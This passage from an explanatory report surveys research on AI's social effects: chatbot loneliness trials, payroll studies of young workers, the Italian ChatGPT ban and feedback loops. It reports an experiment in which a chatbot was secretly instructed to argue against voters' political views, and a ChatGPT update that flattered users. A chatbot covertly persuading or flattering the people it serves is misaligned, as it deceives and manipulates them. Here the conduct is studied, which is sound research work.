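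Zhao and colleagues' experiment partly tests whether hours with a chatbot make people lonely. If they do, the heaviest users should have benefited most from giving it up. The benefit did not depend on how much time people had been spending with AI each day, but it was greater for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. The test isn't conclusive, because participants estimated their own time and everyone had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to qualify. A direct test would randomly assign daily limits to people who already use a chatbot heavily.

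The 2025 result is still useful because heavy use may be a good indicator that someone is struggling, whichever way the causation runs. A company could reasonably offer heavy users a break or some help.

### Do later trials agree?

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with twice as many participants, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers directly changed the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions were "relationship-seeking", meaning they joked, shared things about themselves and claimed to have feelings.

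The relationship-seeking versions increased signs of attachment, including sadness when conversations ended, which was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale. But they had no discernible effect on emotional health or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. Participants assigned to discuss personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This comparison does not show that either kind of conversation was worse than having none.

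The experiment with university students described earlier was smaller, with 296 participants over two weeks (UBC Psychology, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*). UBC News' article of the same title (2026) adds that students felt less negative after talking to the chatbot than after writing in a journal.

| Trial | Participants and length | What chance decided | Result for loneliness |
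|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 finished, four weeks | Text or voice, and topic | No significant difference |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183, three weeks | Companion chatbot or word games | No overall effect |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | Warmth of the chatbot, and topic | No discernible effect of warmth |
| UBC News | 296, two weeks | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | Lower only with a fellow student |
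| Zhao and colleagues | 625, two weeks | Two weeks or one day without AI assistants | Slightly lower after two weeks without |

The first four trials had broadly similar results. Using a chatbot for a few weeks, or using a different kind of chatbot, did not detectably change loneliness, even when people enjoyed the conversations. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a longer, six-week trial of an app designed to improve well-being, also found no significant change in participants' overall score for positive feelings. The app's users felt slightly calmer, with a standardised effect of 0.04.

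The exception is the trial by Zhao and colleagues, which took AI away from established users. The difference in loneliness was still present two weeks after they could use AI again, at 0.16 standard deviations, which makes brief enthusiasm for the experiment a less likely explanation. However, only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey. A larger trial of the same kind with fewer dropouts would be more valuable than another month-long test of a new chatbot.

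### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Studies of political persuasion offer the clearest comparison between short and longer tests. Many experiments have found that a chatbot can change people's opinions in a single conversation, but the researchers usually choose the topic and pay people to discuss it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people choose their own topics.

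They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

- **Covert persuasion.** For eight weeks, the chatbot had instructions to argue against the participant's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was to do so only when the subject arose naturally, and at most once in a relevant session.
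- **One open conversation.** Participants used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, they then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.
- **Comparison.** Participants used the ordinary chatbot throughout and had a final conversation about autumn.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also reported the results as changes in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. Covert persuasion shifted support by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

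Part of the reason is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the covert persuasion group. After five weeks, only a third of that group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to every group's version of the chatbot. Even then, 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned.

The main estimate, 0.034 standard deviations, includes participants who received no argument, because it compares everyone by assigned group. To estimate the effect on those who did receive one, Velez and colleagues divided it by the increase in the share of participants who received an argument, which was 51 percentage points. The result was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect of 0.36. If each covert argument had worked as well as the open conversation, the average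 effect would have been about 0.18 (0.36 × 0.51). By this simple calculation, the rarity of covert arguments explains only about half of the reduction from 0.36 to 0.034.

The mentions were weak. Sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Their effect may also have faded by the final survey, since it was larger, at 0.099 standard deviations, among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the preceding 24 hours. But those people had chosen their own topics, so they may have differed in other ways. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, when it was probably strongest.

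A company that secretly used a chatbot to persuade people would run some risk of discovery. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. They did not send significantly fewer messages, so usage figures alone would not have clearly revealed their suspicion. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside audits could detect covert persuasion, because it has to appear in the chatbot's replies.

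The result may not generalise to every kind of political influence. The experiment covered one issue and used deliberately restrained instructions, and participants knew they were in a study. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive instead of just instructing it. Even a 1-point shift could decide a close election if it were real and occurred among all voters.

### Why short tests misjudge slow effects

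Velez and colleagues show why, even if one conversation moves opinion by 21 points, eight weeks of exposure may move it by less. A short test measures the effect of a particular conversation once it takes place. The long-run effect also depends on how often such conversations occur, how strong they are in ordinary use, and how quickly the effect fades.

Short tests can also lead a company to overestimate how much users will enjoy a warm chatbot a month later. In the first session of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants found the warm, relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the colder ones.

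A short test can also miss an effect. Kirk and colleagues found that after a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot, people were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future and about 5 points more likely to believe that AI systems are really conscious. They found neither effect in another 1,506 people who had only one conversation and were questioned a month later. Researchers therefore can't correct the results of short tests by a standard factor, and have to run a trial for about as long as the effect takes to develop.

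### How many people a rare harm requires

All these trials are far too small to detect a rare harm such as psychosis. Suppose that a serious problem affects 1 person in 1,000 over the course of a trial, and that using a chatbot doubles this to 2 in 1,000. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the trial's power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

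n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 to the 80% power. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the part in square brackets is 0.002995 and the squared difference is 0.000001. Dividing the first by the second gives 2,995, and multiplying by about 7.85 gives roughly 23,500 people per group, or 47,000 in total. The researchers would expect about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other.

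In practice, the trial would need more participants. If people dropped out as often as in the OpenAI and MIT trial, about 122,000 would have to start. If only half of the chatbot group used the chatbot, the rate in that group would rise only to 1.5 in 1,000, and about 78,000 people in each group would have to finish.

A small trial that finds no serious harm is only weak reassurance. If none of 981 participants became seriously ill, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, that rate would mean about 2.7 million seriously ill people.

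Researchers need fewer participants if they study people at higher risk. If the rates were 2% and 4%, about 1,140 people per group would be enough. It would be hard to justify asking people with a history of psychosis to use a chatbot more, but researchers could ask some who already use one to stop for a few months. Companies have enough users for much larger experiments, but Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and agree to take part. That would rule out the easiest option, an A/B test that users don't know about.

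### When one person's use affects others

Even a very large trial of individuals can miss interference, which occurs when one person's use of a system affects people who do not use it. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 7.7% of the comments from people who gave up AI for two weeks mentioned turning to others for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes. Those relatives may also have felt less lonely, or they may have felt interrupted, but the researchers did not survey them.

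If the relative had been in the comparison group, her loneliness might have fallen too, and the difference between the groups would have understated the effect. This probably happened rarely, because Zhao and colleagues recruited people online from across the United States. But they still measured what happens when one person gives up AI while nearly everyone else keeps using it. The effect may be different in a society where everybody stops, or where nobody had started.

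In an invented example, using a chatbot adds 2 points to a person's loneliness score, and having friends who all use one adds another 5, because those friends call less often. A trial that assigns scattered individuals would find an effect of 2 points, since participants' friends behave alike in both groups. If the whole population went from no use to universal use, loneliness would rise by 7 points.

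Trials can also overstate the benefits of AI use. A job applicant who uses AI to write a better cover letter may be more likely to get an interview. A trial of individual applicants would find this benefit, but it would disappear if every applicant used AI, because the employer would still have the same number of interviews to offer.

Researchers can capture some of the effects that spread between people by randomly assigning whole schools or workplaces, so that friends and colleagues receive the same treatment. This requires a larger sample, because people in the same school resemble one another and each additional pupil adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each school and ρ measures how alike they are. With 100 pupils per school and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is 2.98, so a trial that would otherwise need 800 pupils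 would need about 2,400, in 24 schools. Effects on a national labour market or an election spread too widely for this design, so researchers have to compare whole societies.

### The Facebook and Instagram election studies

Social media researchers met these difficulties before chatbots became popular. Around the 2020 US election, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran a series of large experiments with academics. They recruited participants by placing survey invitations at the top of users' feeds in August 2020, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

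*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that replaced participants' algorithmically ranked feeds with ones that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, participants saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly. In a related experiment, summarised by Princeton SPIA (2023), researchers removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users. These users saw much less political news, but their attitudes did not detectably change.

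These are good estimates of what happens when one person's feed changes for three months, but much weaker evidence about whether ranking algorithms have polarised the country. The participants' friends still had the usual feed, and politicians and newspapers kept writing posts that would do well in it. An experiment on individuals could not remove that influence or undo the participants' years of earlier exposure.

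The later dispute concerned the feed study's comparison group, which was still using the ranked feed. After the election, Meta made dozens of temporary emergency changes, known as "break-glass" measures, to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* reports that five social scientists published a letter in *Science* in September 2024 objecting that the study had not accounted for these measures. The critics' analysis, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that the measures had reduced misinformation in the comparison group.

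The random assignment still held, so the study compared similar groups and the difference between them was real. But the ranked feed was not in its normal state for part of the study, so readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation. This objection is strong for the finding about untrustworthy content. Its implications for polarisation are less clear, because nobody knows whether attitudes would have differed if the ranked feed had contained more misinformation.

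Chatbot trials are open to the same problem because a company can change a model or its instructions during a trial. Velez and colleagues added the economic news and suggested topics to their chatbot partway through their trial, but they made the same changes for every group and reported them. Researchers who depend on a company's product can't control its updates. Before agreeing to run a trial, they can ask the company for a dated list of every change made during it, to be published with the results.

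## Population statistics and the problem of attribution

A trial of scattered individuals cannot show what happens to a labour market, or to a generation of students, once nearly everyone can use AI. To study that, researchers look for effects in data that governments, colleges and companies already collect, such as payroll records, health surveys and exam results. Unlike usage logs, these data include people who don't use AI. But nobody assigned people to use AI or go without it, so researchers must choose a comparison group afterwards, and much of the dispute about AI and jobs is about whether they chose the right one.

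### How difference-in-differences works

The usual method is called difference-in-differences. Researchers choose a group that AI is likely to affect and a group that it is less likely to affect. They measure how much each group changed over the same period, then subtract one change from the other:

effect = (exposed group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

In an invented example, there are 100 jobs in occupations exposed to AI and 100 in other occupations. Two years after the launch of a chatbot, 90 of the exposed jobs and 96 of the others remain. The exposed jobs fell by 10 and the others by 4, so the estimated effect is −10 − (−4) = −6 jobs. The fall of 4 represents the effect of everything else that happened in those two years, such as a weak economy.

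The estimate is correct only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, which is called the parallel-trends assumption. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the launch, but not whether they would have continued to do so without AI. If the exposed occupations had hired too many people and were going to lose 7 jobs anyway, the true effect of AI would be only −3.

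The method also assumes that AI did not affect the comparison group. Suppose one of the 96 is a displaced worker who moved from an exposed job, which is a form of interference. Without AI, both groups would have fallen to 95 jobs, so the true effect on exposed jobs is −5. The net effect on the economy is a loss of only 4 jobs, because the displaced worker still has one.

The comparison can also understate job losses. If AI eliminated 2 jobs in the other occupations, perhaps because dismissed office workers stopped eating out, those occupations would have had 98 jobs without it, and the true effect on exposed jobs would be −8. The subtraction cancels any effect that AI has on both groups, a problem economists call the "missing intercept".

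### Young workers in American payroll data

The best-known application concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, then divided them into five groups.

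Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of mass job losses.

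The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. The departure rate of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell at least as much as that of young workers in the least exposed occupations. Trends in base pay differed little between the two groups.

A year earlier, the same calculation gave a shortfall of 15%. Earlier versions of the study were better known for two other figures, 13% and then 16%, which came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. Treating 13%, 16% and 19% as a trend therefore mixes two measures. The researchers have also turned the study into a public tracker, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which should make such comparisons easier to check.

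Some details of the pattern do suggest that AI is a cause. Using Anthropic's data on Claude conversations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to Claude from those in which they mostly work with it. Young workers' employment fell only in the first group. The decline was also steepest in the states that use Claude most. This is weaker evidence, because those states' economies may also differ in other ways.

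Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results early indicators, not causal estimates. The results may not hold for the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll sample, but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the discrepancy. But ADP's clients are larger than the average employer, so if young people found work at small firms outside the sample, the payroll data would overstate their losses.

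### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

Two economists at Google, a company with an obvious interest in the answer, think the main cause was higher borrowing costs. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) shows that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released.

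They also doubt that firms could have reacted to ChatGPT so quickly. Among young software engineers and customer service workers, nearly half of the decline had already happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for companies. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, also finds the timing somewhat surprising, given how limited AI models were in 2022.

A general slowdown in hiring can look like a problem specific to the young. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, in which employers hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year. At the end of the year there are no 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 has shrunk by a quarter. Every older group is the same size as before, because younger colleagues have aged into it.

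The same arithmetic weakens one of the arguments that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. If hiring of 22-year-olds in the imaginary occupation fell by a fifth in 2022 and stayed there, the young group would lose 5% of its original size each year, as the shortfall spread to one more of its four ages, and the full 20% loss would not appear until 2026. A widening gap therefore doesn't prove that its cause is still growing. Someone who blames interest rates would still have to explain why hiring didn't recover when rates came down.

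Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the rival explanations more directly by adjusting for other characteristics of each occupation. The table gives the change in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, in a sample of firms that goes back to 2018. The intervals are calculated from the standard errors in their paper.

| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
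|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to 1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to 3.2 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI. This is evidence against the interest-rate explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the measure of sensitivity is based on data from before 2020, mainly reflects goods-producing industries, and doesn't separate young workers from older ones.

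Over-hiring during the pandemic explains part of the longer history. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed until mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise and were more or less complete by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. The decline extends beyond technology, since excluding computer occupations barely changes the estimate and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly. Still, the two groups were not moving in parallel before ChatGPT, so nobody can be confident that they would have done so later without it.

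Education is the hardest explanation to rule out. Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap, and the remainder could be due to chance. If the pandemic disrupted graduates' education, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason, this adjustment is appropriate and AI may have had little effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people acquire at university, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Payroll data cannot show which explanation is right.

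The researchers have become more cautious about the early years. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported that once they controlled for changes at each firm, the decline became significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably contributed to the earlier fall. Their August update adds that estimates with these controls are sensitive to how they process the data. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2026) in June, "Whatever it is, it's not going away," and the evidence supports that statement better than it supports any particular cause.

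### A Danish study of firms that use chatbots

None of these tests uses information about which firms adopted AI, because ADP's data do not identify the firms. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses that information for Denmark. With the national statistics office, the researchers invited 115,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, from accountants to teachers, to take a survey in late 2023, and did the same a year later. About 25,000 people replied each time. The researchers then linked the replies to official records of each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

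Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that chatbot use had close to zero effect on earnings and hours, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. They found no gain in earnings even for people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. People who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement did earn about 9% more than similar people who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, but the gap was just as large before ChatGPT. A simple comparison would therefore have been misleading, so the estimates use difference-in-differences, which removes the earlier gap.

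Chatbots did change people's work. In workplaces that promoted them, roughly 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking the chatbot's output. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, mostly from dealing with students' use of it. These changes would not appear in earnings records. Users were also more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, often a better-paid one, but too few had moved to affect average earnings.

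To study hiring, Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not. Total hours and the share of early-career workers changed in the same way at both. The early-career share in Denmark's exposed occupations has fallen by about 0.6 percentage points, a decline like the American one. The data rule out an effect of more than a third of a point at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. About 43% of workplaces did, so encouragement could account for at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33) of the decline.

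Humlum and Vestergaard call this upper limit small, but it is nearly a quarter of the decline, so it is less reassuring than the central estimate of about zero.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Both studies found fewer young workers in exposed occupations, but they reached different results about AI because they made different comparisons. The American study compares exposed occupations with other occupations, while the Danish one compares workplaces within the same occupation. If every accountancy firm hired fewer juniors, whether or not it used chatbots, the American method would show a large gap and the Danish method would show none.

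This could happen because AI is not the cause. It could also happen if firms stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, or if their clients start using chatbots instead of paying an accountant. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that hiring cuts made in anticipation would push their estimates towards zero. They argue that wider effects of this kind are small, partly because 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. But they surveyed only people who had a job in one of these occupations, and people who never got such a job would be better placed to notice that firms had stopped advertising for juniors.

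Some workers in the Danish comparison group also used AI. About 41% of workers had tried chatbots at work where the employer offered no encouragement, tools or training, compared with 76% where the employer offered encouragement alone. If using a chatbot reduced the hours needed from each user by 5%, this 35-percentage-point difference in use would produce a difference of only 1.75% in total hours between the two groups, which is too small for the study to rule out.

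Timing can explain only part of the disagreement. The Danish records end in December 2024, and AI systems have improved greatly since then, but the American payroll gap was already large by 2024.

Researchers can't settle the question with more payroll data alone. They would need records from after 2024 that show both whom a firm hired and how much it used AI. They would also benefit from interviews with the people who decide on hiring. A manager may know something a payroll file doesn't show, which is whether a junior post disappeared because the budget shrank, because a chatbot now does the work, or because the board had read that a chatbot would soon be able to do it.

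### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

News reports often rely on a simpler measure, the number of layoffs that companies publicly blame on AI. This count identifies a cause, but it would miss most of what the payroll study found. For example, a firm with 100 young workers might normally lose 30 a year and hire 30 replacements. If it hires only 19, it ends the year with 89, the same 11% fall as in the payroll data, without laying anyone off.

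A count of job cuts that companies attribute to AI can also be too high or too low. A company that dismisses people because sales are weak may prefer to tell investors that AI is making it more efficient, and nobody has to verify the reason. Another company may not mention AI because it wants to avoid bad publicity. Even an honest announcement doesn't show whether the company would have cut the jobs anyway or whether it hired other people later.

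The Danish results are another reason for caution, since job losses were no higher at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. But layoffs may still matter in some places. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs in California. Announcements are most useful for detection because they give researchers a company and a date to investigate.

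### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that affects some people and not others. It can provide a better comparison group than occupations or firms that differ in many ways. From 31 March to 28 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues explain in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the regulator gave no warning and was not responding to ChatGPT's economic effects, so the ban is unlikely to have coincided with some other change in how Italians were working.

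Several researchers used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing website that dates every public contribution. Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), within weeks. A year later they replaced it with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) then examined a longer period.

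| Analysis | Developers | Period | Result of losing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | More than 8,000 professionals in Italy and other European countries | Hourly output around the ban | Output about 50% lower for two business days, then a recovery |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | More than 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after | No systematic change in experienced developers' overall output; the less experienced were about 10% more likely to be active for two business days |
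| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | Productivity 6.4% lower |

The three results differ sharply, although all three analyses use difference-in-differences on the same event. A ban determines who lost access, but researchers still have to choose which developers to study, which countries to compare them with, how to measure output and what period to cover.

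The longest study is probably the best guide to effects on productivity, because software projects take weeks and four days of data may capture little more than people's immediate reactions. But over a longer period, Italy and its neighbours are more likely to diverge for unrelated reasons. The findings on beginners also conflict. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced developers produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while Bonabi and colleagues found that novices gained the most productivity from it. More data on the same four weeks may not resolve the conflict.

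Italy's ban on ChatGPT is useful for attribution because it removed one named product. But GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also runs on OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy, and people could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative evidence that more Italians did so, but Bonabi and colleagues concluded that such workarounds made little difference to their results. The ban shows what ChatGPT added to the tools that remained, and a ban on all AI assistants might have had a larger effect.

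These studies measured code, but Italy's four-week ban might in principle also have reduced loneliness slightly, as two weeks without AI assistants did in the trial by Zhao and colleagues. Detecting such a change would have required surveying Italians about loneliness before and during April 2023, and asking people in a neighbouring country the same questions.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

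Researchers can study a product's effects on health when it arrives in different places at different times and a good health survey is already running, as happened with Facebook. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to one group of colleges after another until September 2006, when anyone could join. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) established when it reached 775 colleges and combined these dates with 17 rounds of a large survey of students' health.

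Braghieri and colleagues first compared students at colleges that had just received Facebook with students at colleges still waiting for it. This comparison removes permanent differences between colleges, such as a more stressful academic culture, and changes that affected students everywhere. Colleges that got Facebook early might still have been changing differently from the rest, so the researchers allowed each group of colleges its own steady trend. They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey round, who had had access to Facebook for different lengths of time.

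Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a rise in depression from 25 to 27 students in every 100. The effect was strongest among students whose characteristics, such as age and sex, put them at higher risk of mental illness. It also grew over the two and a half years that the data cover, so a trial lasting a few weeks might have missed most of it.

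Because Facebook reached a whole college at once, the estimate includes effects on students who hardly used it, such as someone who heard about fewer parties after invitations moved online. A trial that pays scattered individuals to give up a product misses these effects.

The study has limits that would apply to any product that keeps changing. The blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that Facebook during the period studied lacked a content feed and other features now associated with social media. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. That figure is much less secure than their estimate for the original rollout, because it depends on strong assumptions, including that an effect measured in 2004–2006 still applied years later to a very different product.

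ChatGPT had no comparable release schedule. It became available in most of the world on the same day, and OpenAI took about a day to release the April 2025 update that made it more flattering. A company could create better evidence by introducing a major feature in randomly chosen regions over several months and publishing the dates in advance. But someone waiting for a new ChatGPT feature could get something similar from another company, whereas Facebook had few close substitutes when it spread across colleges.

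### From AI in general to a named system

A claim that "AI" caused an outcome can mean three different things, and each requires its own comparison.

| What the claim blames | Example | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | AI has reduced hiring of young accountants | Similar people, firms or places with much more and much less AI use, after ruling out other causes |
| One product | ChatGPT has reduced it | A change in access to ChatGPT while access to other AI stays the same |
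| A design choice | ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations has made users more dependent on it | Two versions of the same product that differ only in that feature |

The labour-market studies address the first kind of claim. No single result can establish it, so researchers look for a pattern that AI would produce and other explanations would not. A decline concentrated in tasks that people hand over to AI is stronger evidence than a general decline in office jobs. The claim can also be true even if nobody uses an AI system. If firms stop hiring because they expect AI to improve, that expectation, rather than any AI product, has reduced employment, and usage logs would not record the effect.

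Near-universal adoption is the main obstacle, because it removes the comparison group. Suppose AI use lowers a test score by 5 points, and 90% of pupils use it in one group of schools and 80% in another. The average scores will differ by only half a point. Comparing today's pupils with those of 2021 avoids this problem, but much else about school has changed since then.

Attributing an effect to one product is harder because people use several. A student might draft an essay with ChatGPT and check it with Claude. Software companies also build other firms' models into their own products, so a worker may not know which model she is using. Public data rarely help, because a health survey may not include questions about chatbots, and the Danish survey, which covered them in detail, did not record when each person started using them. Providers' figures on adoption by country or industry don't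 show what happened to individual users. Researchers would need people's permission to link their usage records to their health, school or employment records. They would also need an event that changed access to one product, such as the Italian ban.

Population statistics are almost useless for measuring the effects of a design choice. OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update after four days, and no annual survey or monthly employment figure could isolate its effects. Even a feature that lasts for a year will overlap with several new models. The best evidence comes from random assignment, either in an A/B test or in a trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues, who changed only how warm a chatbot was. The company that runs the product can most easily run these experiments, and it also has the record of what changed and when.

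Delayed effects make all three kinds of claim harder to test. If firms hired too few junior accountants in 2023, a shortage of experienced ones might not appear until the 2030s. The chatbots of 2023 will be out of use by then, and researchers will be able to link the shortage to them only if someone has kept a record of which firms used them.

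## How people and systems change each other over time

Many AI systems and their users influence each other. This differs from a slow effect that runs in only one direction, such as a shortage of experienced accountants ten years after firms stop hiring junior ones. When a music service recommends a sad song and the listener plays it to the end, the service counts this as evidence that she likes sad songs. After a year, both her taste and the recommendations may have changed, and it would be hard to say which changed first.

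*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) defines co-evolution as a process in which people and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. It mostly covers recommender systems, which suggest songs, products, posts or routes. People's choices produce the data that train the recommender, its suggestions influence their next choices, and those choices go into the next round of training. Chatbots have a looser version of this loop. When OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings to train the ChatGPT update of April 2025, users' liking for praise helped shape a model that then praised them more.

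### How a feedback loop differs from drift and delay

In co-evolution, the system changes people and their behaviour changes the system. This differs from input drift, which engineers often notice, where the data a model receives no longer resemble the data it learned from. For example, a system that predicts demand for hospital beds may do worse in an unusually bad flu season, but it did not cause the flu. Co-evolution also differs from a delayed effect, which can occur without any change to the product. A brand of cigarettes can cause cancer after thirty years even if the manufacturer never changes the recipe.

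Distinguishing drift from feedback loops matters because retraining is a sensible response to drift but can help cause a feedback loop. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. Each day, officers go to the districts where a system predicts the most crime. They discover crimes there because that is where they are looking, and their reports go back into the system, which sends them to the same districts again. Eventually the simulated distribution of crime no longer resembles the historical one, because the reports, though accurate, increasingly reflect where the police went.

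### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) describe this kind of loop mathematically. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default.

In ordinary machine learning, a model with settings θ tries to make its average error as small as possible on a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed population with D(θ), the population that results when people live with the predictions of model θ. A company that retrains regularly chooses each new model to fit the population that the previous one produced:

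θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the smallest average error on D(θₜ)

A model is "performatively stable" if retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the measure of error is well behaved and the population does not react too strongly to changes in the model.

A hypothetical companion app illustrates how this can affect monitoring. The app uses a model to predict how many minutes a day its average user will spend talking to it, and sends more reminders when the prediction is higher. Average use is 10 + 0.5θ minutes a day, where θ is the prediction. The company starts with a prediction of zero and then retrains the model to match the latest average.

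| Round | Prediction (θ) | Actual average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 19.99 | 0.01 |

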